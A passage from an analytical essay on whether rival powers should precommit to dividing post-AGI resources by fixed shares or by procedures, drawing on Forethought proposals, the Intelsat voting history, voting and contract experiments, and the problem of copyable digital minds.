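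However, a share does not protect its owner from what other owners do with theirs. B could spend its 5,000 units on weapons that destroy A's share. Moorhouse would therefore consider restricting uses that others regard as serious harms, such as building weapons, while leaving most plans for the resources out of the early agreement. A list of permitted uses would be a much larger commitment than a short list of banned ones, because it would rule out every use that nobody thought of when writing it.

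Some readers wanted a different kind of deal when Moorhouse posted his summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026). A commenter called OscarD suggested that the United States and China build one superintelligence together, with each side having some influence over its decisions, because he feared that two separate powers would threaten each other, fight or waste resources in competition. A joint system would prevent conflict between owners, but if it had bad values, there would be no second owner who might do better.

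Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that powers able to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe, which amounts to a ban on a single use. The ban looks like a poor deal in Moorhouse's model, since each power holds 10 units today and values the race at 100. But the model includes no risk that the AI causes a disaster. If a disaster would leave both powers with 1 unit, they should prefer the ban to racing once the risk exceeds 50%, and to an even split followed by development once it exceeds about 73%. Powers that considered a disaster far worse than losing would want the ban at much lower risks.

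Even a short list of prohibited uses can be hard to maintain against a stronger party. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic wanted its contract to prevent the US military from using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The military insisted on "all lawful purposes" and would not let a supplier set further limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

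### Deciding before anyone understands the trade

Moorhouse thinks the main objection to early deals is that people may decide prematurely. His example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of the national wealth. According to Moorhouse, most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about stock markets and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, so a few insiders became extremely rich. The vouchers were not the only cause, because from 1995 the government also pledged stakes in large state companies to bankers in exchange for loans. Still, the example shows a weakness in fixed shares, which is that an equal division stays equal only if the owners cannot sell, or if they understand what they are selling.

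Governments are better informed than most voucher holders, but no adviser can yet tell them what a star or a thousandth of the Sun's output is worth. They might also misjudge their own values. A government might sign because it sees little use for a second 5,000 units, then discover purposes for which each additional unit is worth as much as the last.

Such a mistake would do little harm if the power had signed an even split at even odds, because 5,000 units is also what it could have expected from the race. It could do much more harm in a lopsided deal. Under the logarithmic utility, a power with a 10% chance of winning would accept as little as 3 units. If it later came to value every unit equally, it would have given up a gamble with an expected value of 1,000 units. The case for early agreement is therefore strongest for powers that have similar chances of winning.

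Moorhouse answers by separating bad luck from bad judgement. The eventual winner of the race will wish it had not agreed to share, but that doesn't make its decision unwise, any more than insuring a house is a mistake if it never burns down. To guard against errors of judgement, he suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, capping what they can commit, and setting rules for voiding agreements that were clearly misconceived. He would permit a few of the most promising deals first and add others gradually.

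In a comment on Forethought and finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why the parties should specify terms at all. If future AI can judge whether a deal was foolish, the parties could write down only the general principles of exchange and rely on wiser people or systems to apply them fairly. He suspected that wise deals would look quite different from anything in the paper. His approach would spare A and B from valuing things they don't understand, but the winner would then have 10,000 units at stake in how someone interprets a principle. Even a seemingly precise principle, such as "each side receives a share that both would have accepted at even odds", allows the loser anything from 100 to 9,900 units in Moorhouse's model.

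## Fixing who decides in advance: votes, vetoes and conventions

Under Cotton-Barratt's approach, A and B would depend on whoever interprets their principles. A procedural precommitment would let them choose that interpreter, or at least the rules for choosing one, before either knows who will win. In a work-in-progress note published by Forethought, MacAskill proposes an almost purely procedural arrangement. The United States would promise now to hold an international convention when an intelligence explosion begins, without promising any particular result.

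### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

A panel of leading experts would decide when the explosion had begun. Benchmarks for AI capability, AI investment and the wider economy would guide the panel but not bind it. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and host the convention. Delegates would draft treaties on problems that existing law barely covers, such as new weapons of mass destruction, solar power in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. They could also take up problems nobody has thought of yet.

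Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own AI development and did not try to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. MacAskill mainly has China and some European countries in mind. The delegates would give input, but he expects the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", since it would be unlikely to agree otherwise. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations. Countries earned membership partly by joining the war against the Axis powers, but the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

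The proposal settles the trigger, the host and the conditions of entry, but not the votes, the threshold or the default. Suppose A is the host and B a guest. If the month ends without agreement, A can resume its AI programme, and B has gained only a hearing. B's influence has to come from outside the rules, which is why MacAskill wants the panel to act while other countries can still make credible threats, for example to withhold essential equipment or even to retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the two-power case, the surplus from a deal shrinks by about nine tenths as A's chance of winning rises from 80% to 99%.

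MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could help enforce the promise by forming a union whose members would stop work after the trigger unless the United States kept to the plan. But their leverage depends on the project still needing them, and an intelligence explosion begins when AI systems start to do the researchers' work.

Even if the convention produced treaties, the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill replies that the country might choose to keep them, or that the treaties could require further AI development to happen in an international collaboration. The first reply relies on American goodwill. The second would work better, but the United States would have to give up sole control while it was ahead.

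A commenter on the note raised a different worry, that most world leaders do not expect an intelligence explosion. Many might see the treaty as a waste of time, while others might make large concessions because they think they will never have to honour them. The second group would make it easier to sign an agreement early, but they would also have a strong incentive to dispute the panel's finding when it came.

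### Why not write the rules now?

The alternative MacAskill finds most compelling is to write substantive rules for all of these issues as soon as possible, rather than work on what he calls a "buck-passing" solution. Even minimal rules might discourage countries from racing or stealing model weights.

He replies that delegates to a later convention could use AI systems to help them deliberate. The delegates would also know more about how the transition was likely to unfold, and more governments would take it seriously. He adds that planning a convention would probably increase the number of substantive rules written beforehand. Most of the work on a new country's constitution often takes place long before its convention meets.

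This reply is persuasive for questions where better information matters more than bargaining position, such as whether digital beings can suffer, but less so for the division of resources. MacAskill's own timing argument implies that a convention at the start of an intelligence explosion may come too late, because the parties may already know who is ahead. In the earlier calculation, each power lost more than a third of the value of an even split by waiting for that news. The delay would be justified only if whatever else they learned in the meantime were worth more than that loss.

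MacAskill's decision to put many issues before one convention may reduce this loss. He favours a single convention because the issues interact and will probably become urgent at about the same time. It would also let delegates trade concessions across issues. For example, B could accept a smaller share of the asteroids in return for limits on A's weapons, which B could not do if separate conventions handled the two subjects.

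### When rules are easier to accept than results

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic argument for agreeing on procedures first in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Someone voting on a particular tax usually knows whether they will have to pay it, but someone choosing the rule a country will use to pass all its taxes for decades does not know how often they will be in the majority. Self-interest alone gives them a reason to choose a rule that works reasonably well for everyone, because they could end up in anyone's position.

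The argument works best when a rule will govern many decisions and the same people will not always win. It works less well for a rule that will divide 10,000 units once, because each power can see which voting rule favours it and may argue over the rule as fiercely as over the units. A convention that covers a dozen subjects is closer to what Buchanan and Tullock had in mind than a council that covers only one.

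They also asked how many members should have to consent to a decision. Raising the threshold reduces the harm each member can expect from decisions made without its consent, and unanimity eliminates it. But raising the threshold also increases each member's burden of deciding, which includes time and bargaining. This burden rises steeply near unanimity because any single member can hold out for a better offer. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the harm and the burden, and there is no general reason for this to be a simple majority.

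Suppose ten countries are choosing how many of them must consent to a decision. The harm from being outvoted is 14 points for each country whose consent is not required, and the burden of reaching a decision, in points, is the square of the number whose consent is required.

| Countries that must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| 6 | 56 | 36 | 92 |
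| 7 | 42 | 49 | 91 |
| 8 | 28 | 64 | 92 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

These countries should require seven votes. If faster technology doubled the cost of deciding, the best threshold would fall to three or four. If higher stakes instead raised the cost of being outvoted from 14 points to 20, the countries should require unanimity. An intelligence explosion would probably raise both costs, and if both rose by these amounts, the best threshold would be five. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it takes more than speed to justify letting a few countries decide, or more than high stakes to justify giving everyone a veto. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that different kinds of decisions need different thresholds, with the highest for those that could harm a member most.

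Two powers have fewer options. A and B can each have a veto, let one of them decide for both, or bring in someone else. Suppose they give a third member the casting vote, and expect that member to be equally likely to choose an even split or to award the winner 7,000 units and the loser 3,000. Using the same logarithmic utility as before, each power would value this arrangement at about 4,790 units before the race. Leaving the division open would therefore be worth about 210 units less to each than a fixed even split, a small loss if the third member could also deal with unforeseen problems.

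The arrangement loses value quickly if the procedure might fail. With a 10% chance that the winner ignores the third member and keeps everything, it would be worth only about 3,250 units to each power. A fixed split with the same chance of failure would be worth about 3,380, so most of the loss comes from weak enforcement rather than from using a procedure instead of a fixed split.

### How Intelsat divided its votes

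Governments have used a procedure of this kind for a technology in which one country had a large lead. In 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its history. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but it wanted to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and needed other governments to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

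Each member's votes depended on how much it would use the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam or Puerto Rico. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, Soviet officials asked why American planners emphasised telephone traffic and did not give television more weight. They also raised a concern about American majority control.

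The United States began with 61% of the votes, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each, according to the annex in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Countries that joined later could receive a combined maximum of 17%, and every founder's share shrank in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but 83% of 60.1% is just under half.

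The United States held a majority of the votes, so it could take ordinary decisions alone. For 14 listed matters, however, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some support from Europe. If the members had not decided after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for four of these matters: the type of satellite for the first global network, and the related budgets, contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply exactly enough votes, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them for good. The United States had insisted on bringing the three allies into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

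The 60-day rule was one way to balance the two costs that Buchanan and Tullock described. It gave the members time to seek wider support, then lowered the threshold for the decisions where delay would do the most damage. The higher threshold remained for the other ten matters, including charges and the committee's own rules of procedure.

Europe's power to block decisions depended on which countries joined, as well as on the threshold it had negotiated. If new members took their full 17%, Canada, Australia and Japan would together hold only about 7%, too little to provide the 8.5 points. But the new members could provide even the full 12.5 points without any European votes.

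Forethought notes that the members made most decisions unanimously. This could mean that the voting rules rarely mattered, or that members compromised because they knew who would win a vote.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The founders reached agreement only two years after Congress passed the law that committed the United States to a global system. They moved quickly partly because the American government kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. It also accepted an interim agreement, leaving the permanent terms for later. Both the United States and European governments expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms in a few years. Meanwhile, the United States controlled the early decisions it cared about most, such as the type of satellite.

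The treaty made this promise fairly precise. Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had to convene a conference within three months. The permanent arrangements had to give every party an opportunity to help determine general policy. But the interim agreement would stay in force until its replacement took effect, so the default favoured the United States, which would keep its majority if the talks failed.

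The conference opened on time, in February 1969. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, the American negotiator Abbott Washburn recalled that Intelsat had about 69 members by then, who wanted an international organisation rather than one dominated by the United States. The parties had hoped the new agreement would take effect by the start of 1970, but they did not settle the text until May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

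Under the new terms, reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. If a member's use of the network entitled it to more, the other members divided the excess equally. A substantive proposal needed the support of either at least four members with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three members, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States lost its veto as well as its majority, because it needed three other members to help it block a proposal under the second rule.

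The board also decided procedural questions by simple majority, with one vote per member. Its chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural or substantive, and his ruling stood unless two thirds of the members present overruled it. This gave him some power over how much American votes would count.

Intelsat is evidence that a leading country will sometimes accept, and then honour, a procedure that reduces its power. The evidence is weaker for AI, because the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. Forethought acknowledges that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to make the same trade. However, America's allies had little technology to withhold in 1964. Today, the most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories owned by TSMC in Taiwan, which gives the Netherlands and Taiwan more bargaining power if they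 use it early enough.

### The "Intelsat for AGI" draft

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model into a draft treaty for a joint AGI project. The project's founders would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to chip production. China and Taiwan could join later. The draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

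The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The draft reserves 10% for countries in good standing, which would include those that had neither trained very large AI models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of this 10% would be split equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no votes.

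The United States could take most decisions alone, and no coalition could pass anything without it. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. The United States could pass one alone only if enough of the equity went to companies without votes.

The major decisions cover most of what other countries might fear:

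- which company develops AGI, and whether a private company receives the rights to it
- what limits apply to the AI's values, for example that it must not be loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and which non-members are in good standing
- how to enforce or amend the treaty

Forethought's summary adds that two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision. The draft treaty text omits this condition, which would let any four founders block a major decision. Without it, the United States could replace the votes of reluctant founders with those of later members, much as it could have replaced European votes in Intelsat.

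The draft relies on hardware as well as votes. Half the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI. The switches alone might not be enough, because a government that obtained a usable copy of the weights could run them on other machines.

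Forethought concedes that the United States might reject the kill switches. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. The other founders could then slow the project, but the United States would still have its share.

Like Intelsat's first treaty, the draft is an interim arrangement. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, those five years could contain more than half a century's worth of technological progress. By then, the United States might no longer need its allies' chips or fear their threats. The draft sets no default for a missed deadline. If the interim terms continued, the United States would again gain from a failure to agree.

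The draft also leaves important outcomes open, such as the size of the "fair share of newly-valuable resources" that countries in good standing would receive. If A led the project and B stayed outside, B might expect 5,000 units and receive 50.

In a footnote to the version that Forethought posted on the EA Forum, the author says they have become more doubtful about the whole project since first writing the draft. One reason is that the intelligence explosion may be milder than they had expected. Another is that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

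### Do voters protect people who have no vote?

Any procedure for the AI transition would affect people who could not take part in it, including later generations. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), tested whether voters would leave something for those who came after. Each game began with five players and a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five; otherwise, every later group got nothing. There was an 80% chance that another group would follow, and the players gained nothing by leaving units for it.

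When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only four of the 18 pools that passed to a second group were still full, and none was full by the fourth group. One or two greedy players were usually enough to exhaust a pool.

In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Three moderate players could now overrule two greedy ones. The share of players who proposed 10 units or fewer also rose to 88%, probably because they no longer had to worry that others would take advantage of their restraint.

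Most of the benefit disappeared when Hauser and colleagues applied the vote to only three of the five players and let the other two take what they liked. In simulations of longer games based on the players' choices, 84% of the pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5% did when it bound three. An AI treaty that left out a leading power would have the same weakness, since that country could use up whatever the members had agreed to save.

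Voting also helped when players did not know exactly how much they could safely take. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, set the limit at 40 units but told some groups only that it lay between 30 and 50. When groups knew only this range, 84.6% of those that inherited a full pool preserved it with voting and 23.1% without. When groups knew the limit, the figures were 87.5% and 16.7%. The effect of voting was large in both cases, but the experiment was fairly small, with 40 pools across the four versions.

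Balmford and colleagues also estimated how much of this came from simply taking the median. They simulated the results of applying the median rule to the choices of players who had not voted. With a known limit, this raised the share of pools preserved from 19% to 33%, compared with 90% when players actually voted. Most of the improvement therefore came from players behaving differently because they knew the result would bind everyone.

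Neither experiment compared voting with a fixed limit. A cap of 10 units per player would also have saved every pool in the first experiment. In the second, that cap would have let players take 50 units in total when the safe limit was 40, whereas a cap of 6 would have been safe wherever the limit fell in the range they were given. Voting worked without anyone having to choose the right cap in advance, but only because most players cared about the next group. The same rules would have let a selfish majority take everything.

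A and B would also lack the majority that restrained greedy players in the laboratory. If each has one vote, there is no median between them, and a moderate B cannot outvote a greedy A. They would need other members whose votes the winner had to accept, and a way to enforce the result. The experimenters enforced it by controlling the payments.

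## Which kind of commitment copes better with surprise

In the experiment by Balmford and colleagues, voting spared groups from having to choose a safe cap in advance. The same thought supports procedural commitments in general, and the full argument has four premises:

1. The parties cannot list every circumstance that might arise.
2. In a circumstance they did not list, an agreement that fixes the outcome is either silent or wrong.
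3. A procedure produces a decision in every circumstance.
4. Those who make the decision will know more than the parties know today, and will want roughly what the parties wanted.

If all four are true, A and B should set up a council and leave the shares to it.

The first premise is hard to dispute for the AI transition. But A and B don't need to list every circumstance if their rule gives a sensible result in the ones they never considered. Whether a fixed outcome can do this depends on what the surprise changes: the amount of resources, their kind, who leads the race, or who counts as a party.

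### Surprises about what there is and who wins it

Percentages cope well with surprises about the size of the total. Suppose A and B expect a total of 10,000 units. One treaty promises the loser 5,000 units, and another promises it half of the actual total. The last two columns of the table give the certainty equivalent of each treaty for a power that knows the total but not who will win, using the same logarithmic utility as before.

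| Total units | Winner and loser under the fixed amount | Value of the fixed amount | Value of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 and 5,000 | 2,236 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 95,000 and 5,000 | 21,794 | 50,000 |

If there were only 4,000 units, the winner could not pay the fixed amount. With this utility function, no council could offer both powers more than an even percentage split does, whatever the total. Powers with different attitudes to risk could gain from shares that vary with the total, as Annie and Bob did, but to agree on such shares they only need to foresee that the total might vary.

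Surprises about the kind of resource are harder to handle, because a treaty that promises a percentage has to specify what it is a percentage of. Suppose A wins and hands over half of the 10,000 units of sunlight and asteroids that the treaty covers. A then discovers an unlisted resource worth another 20,000 units. A now has 25,000 units and B has 5,000, although A has kept its word. The treaty could instead promise half of everything valuable, but then somebody would have to decide what is valuable and how to share things that are hard to divide.

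Bans can go wrong in a different way. A treaty that banned large mirrors in orbit because they could serve as weapons would still ban them if they turned out to be the best source of energy. Using a percentage would not fix this, but a council could grant an exception. The second premise is therefore largely correct for surprises about kind.

Substantive commitments usually cope better than procedural ones with surprises about who leads. An even split binds whichever power wins, so A and B have nothing new to decide when one of them pulls ahead. A council is more exposed, because the leader can demand more as its chances improve. In the earlier bargaining example, a power with a 90% chance of winning could obtain 88% of the units. Neither kind of commitment would help if the winner were C, a company or country that had signed nothing, and A and B would be left with 2 units to share.

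### Voters who can be copied

The parties might also be wrong about who has a claim to take part. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider machine minds that have experiences and desires and can make their own decisions. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind quickly and exactly, so growth that would take a human population centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Digital minds would then far outnumber humans, and under ordinary democratic principles they could control taxes, welfare payments and the system of property rights. An earlier LessWrong post, *Ideas wanted*, asked whether democracy could or should survive in a world of copied human minds.

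On the council described earlier, A has 300 million people, B has 1.2 billion, and each person has one vote, so B starts with 80% of the votes. If A creates a million digital minds that share its aims and doubles their number every month, it has a majority after ten months and 80% of the votes soon after the first year. Nobody has broken a rule or miscounted a vote. When a treaty doesn't cover a new situation, its parties can at least see the gap, but this council would go on making valid decisions after it had stopped representing the people who agreed to it.

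Rules that fix outcomes can fail for the same reason if they divide benefits by population. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income to which digital minds have as strong a claim as humans. The payments could quickly exhaust the budget, or fall to what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be far less than a human needs. If A divided its 5,000 units equally among its population, adding 4.5 billion digital minds would cut each human's share to a sixteenth of what it was. A fixed share for each power would be unaffected, since A could not enlarge its half by increasing its population.

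Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes a copy might have to share their own voting power with it. A would then keep 300 million votes however many copies it made. Governments could also limit copying through quotas, or require a bond large enough to support each new mind. Shulman and Bostrom test the fairness of such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans who could duplicate themselves. They think people probably would. They reject the easier solution of treating digital minds as inferior merely because they run on computers.

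These rules have to be in place before the copies vote, because a majority of copies could reject them. The parties can write them in advance only if they foresee this particular surprise, and later ones may be harder to foresee. For example, digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a delegate would experience a one-month convention as 83 years and could prepare far more thoroughly than the human delegates.

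A fixed share of resources could protect humans without relying on their votes. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds that would benefit most, and giving those minds 99.99% while humans keep 0.01%. They argue that the third policy would produce almost as much total welfare as giving the digital minds everything, and that humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves because future wealth would be so vast.

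That last judgement depends on how vast the total is. In the two-power case, 0.01% of the total is one unit, less than the 20 units A and B hold between them today. The total would have to reach 10 million units for humans to receive 1,000.

Shulman and Bostrom think such a compromise would be harder to keep than to describe. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. Humans would then be designing the voters to protect the outcome, and they ask whether consent obtained this way is objectionable.

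### Who controls what the contract leaves out

Economists have studied the same difficulty in business contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recounts the theory he developed with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. Earlier formal work had assumed that a contract covers everything that could happen. Real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, so Grossman and Hart asked who has the right to decide about those things. They called this right residual control, and argued that owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used wherever no contract specifies this.

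In Hart's example, a power plant is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can specify every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may well permit it. Because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant, the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, which economists call a hold-up.

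A plant owner who expects a hold-up might build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs. The owner could instead buy a mine and choose the coal. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to come up with new ideas, because trying them would require permission and the owner could demand part of the gains.

A similar problem could arise between A and B. Suppose A has won the race and put mirrors in orbit. B could spend 1,000 units on a plant that turns the light into 1,800 units of energy. A could spend 300 units improving the mirrors, which would be worth 500 to A. Both projects depend on how the mirrors turn from hour to hour. The treaty entitles B to some light but does not cover this. Whenever one power needs the other's consent, they share the proceeds equally.

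| Who controls the mirrors | B builds the plant | A makes the improvement | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | 200 |
| B | Yes | No | 800 |
| Both, each with a veto | No | No | 0 |

If A controls the mirrors, B has to give up half of the 1,800 units and doesn't recover its costs. If B controls them, A gets only 250 units for an improvement that costs 300. Control should therefore go to B, whose investment matters more, even though A won the race. Equal vetoes would stop both projects here, though they might be the easiest arrangement for two rivals to accept. A treaty that covered everything would let both projects go ahead, for a gain of 1,000 units.

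The parties can avoid the problem if they can specify the investments in the contract. A could then pay B in advance to build the plant. Hart's theory applies when some part of the investment is too hard to describe, such as how well the plant suits these particular mirrors.

The theory changes what the second premise means. When a treaty doesn't cover a question, somebody still decides it, and by default that is whoever holds the asset. If A and B agree only to an even split, they have in effect chosen the winner to decide everything else.

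Control can also shift when circumstances change. Hart describes research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on contracts between venture capitalists and technology start-ups. The investor often gains control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level, and gives up most of its control if the company does very well. A and B could do the same. A might control unlisted resources while the two powers remained evenly matched, and lose that control to a third party if its computing capacity passed a fixed multiple of B's. They would only need to foresee that one of them might become dominant, and to agree on how to measure dominance.

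According to the economics website VoxEU, a critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to leave residual control out of nearly all his recent work. Maskin and Tirole showed that parties who cannot describe future events may not need to, as long as they can foresee what those events might be worth to them. They can write the contract in terms of those values and add penalties that make it worthwhile to report honestly later. This objection is serious for the theory of the firm but weaker here, because A and B may be unable to foresee even the values, and a dominant power could refuse to pay the penalties.

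### When a procedure produces no decision

The formal models of Grossman, Hart and Moore assume that the parties always reach an efficient bargain over whatever the contract left out. The third premise is similarly optimistic. A council on which A and B have equal votes decides nothing when they disagree, so the default applies.

A deadlocked council can be worse than a treaty that doesn't cover the surprise. In the earlier example, the winner finds an unlisted resource worth 20,000 units on top of the expected 10,000. If a council divided everything equally, each power would have 15,000. If a treaty split only the listed resources evenly, the winner would have 25,000 and the loser 5,000, a prospect each power would value at about 11,180 units before the race. If the council had authority over everything but deadlocked, and the winner kept what it held, the winner would have 30,000 and the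 loser 1, a prospect each power would value at only 173 units.

On these figures, the council is better only if its chance of deadlock is below about 7%. The fixed split does well even though the surprise is twice as large as everything the treaty covers, because it guarantees the loser 5,000 units.

A better default would make deadlock less damaging. However, a default is a fixed outcome, so it can fail to cover an unexpected event or give the wrong result. The parties could make the default an equal share of the listed resources, but that would leave the new 20,000 units with the winner. They could extend it to everything of value, but someone would then have to value it all, and the two powers might deadlock over that.

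Adding members lets the council outvote A or B, but a high voting threshold would bring back the hold-outs that worried Buchanan and Tullock. Members may also disagree about whether a new question falls within the council's authority. For example, A could accept every vote on asteroids and still deny that the council had any authority over digital minds.

### Whether later deciders will want the same thing

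The fourth premise makes claims about both knowledge and motives. The claim about knowledge is plausible, for the reasons MacAskill gave in favour of a later convention, but the delegates would also know who was ahead, which could affect their motives.

In the Forethought paper, Moorhouse considers a compromise in which A and B would agree now only on resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and commit to negotiating the rest near the end of that period. He points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. He thinks that provision may have made the treaty possible. But if A or B had become much stronger by the time they negotiated again, the new terms would favor the stronger power. Both might therefore race to be the stronger one when the first agreement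 expired, and the agreement could collapse early.

The claim about motives is weaker. Moorhouse suggests each side may be unsure how its own values and ways of making decisions will change, especially if its leaders rely on AI advice they do not fully understand or trust. A government could also fall and leave its seat on the council to people who never supported the agreement.

The winner would no longer need insurance, so its interests would diverge from the original bargain even if its values stayed the same. A's delegates could be the same people who signed the treaty, with the same loyalties and better information, and still vote against sharing.

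The fourth premise therefore holds only where winning the race does not change what a power wants. Afterward, both powers would still want a council to respond sensibly to a new disease, but a selfish winner would no longer want the council to divide the units evenly.

### An experiment with rigid and flexible contracts

Leaving a decision open may also cause resentment. Hart and Moore proposed in 2008 that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A seller whose contract allows any price from 40 to 140 may feel cheated by a price of 50, while a seller who agreed to exactly 40 gets what they expected. Someone who feels cheated may then do the work badly without breaking the contract.

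Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested this by having students in Zurich trade in a laboratory market for 15 rounds. Each buyer chose a rigid contract, which fixed the price, or a flexible one, which set a range from which the buyer later picked the price. Two sellers then bid for the contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. The top was always 140 points.

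After the auction, a computer drew the seller's cost, with an 80% chance of 20 points and a 20% chance of 80 points. Both sides saw the result. If they traded, the buyer paid and the seller chose the quality. Cutting quality cost the seller 5 points and reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 points to 100, so a purely selfish seller would never do it.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
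|---|---|---|
| Chance that trade fails | 20% | 0% |
| Sales with reduced quality, low cost | 6% | 25% |
| Sales with reduced quality, high cost | No trade | 30% |
| Average profit for the buyer | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Average profit for the seller | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Trades failed because the experiment's rules kept every rigid price below the high cost. The differences in quality came from the sellers. When costs were low, they cut quality about four times as often under flexible contracts as under rigid ones, even though buyers paid them more (51 points on average, compared with 41). Fehr and colleagues conclude that sellers accepted a low price if competition had set it, but held it against a buyer who could have paid more.

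Buyers earned more with rigid contracts, but the two sides' combined profit was about 96 points under either kind, so flexibility shifted profit from buyers to sellers. If the chance of a high cost had been above about 48% and everyone had behaved the same way, buyers would have done better with flexible contracts.

Narrowing the price range removed much of the resentment. When Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the range from 140 points to 95, just enough to permit trade at the high cost, sellers reduced quality in only 5% of high-cost sales and 19% of low-cost ones. Buyers with flexible contracts then earned about 77 points on average, nearly as much as buyers with rigid contracts had earned in the main experiment, and trade never failed.

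Competition also mattered. When a random draw replaced the auction but produced the same spread of prices, sellers reduced quality in 16% of sales under rigid contracts, up from 6% with the auction, and rigid contracts were no longer clearly more profitable for buyers. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder describe a slightly different test without competition, where the figure was 33%.

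The main experiment did not let the parties renegotiate when a rigid contract prevented a worthwhile trade. In a later study, *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, the same three economists added renegotiation and informal agreements. They report that the central effect persisted, although some new patterns of behaviour appeared.

A market game can show that this kind of resentment exists and that people will pay to act on it. Similarly, if a treaty council could have given B anything from 1,000 to 9,000 units and gave it 3,000, B might delay inspections or share less safety research without breaking any rule. The game cannot show how often governments would do this. The students earned about 59 Swiss francs each for two hours and were randomly matched with new trading partners every round. A and B would have to deal with each other for decades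 and could do far more damage.

Buyers and sellers in the experiment also knew both possible costs and the odds of each, so it tested flexibility against a known risk rather than unforeseen events. Rigid terms would probably do worse against unforeseen events, because nobody could judge beforehand whether the failures would be rare enough to tolerate.

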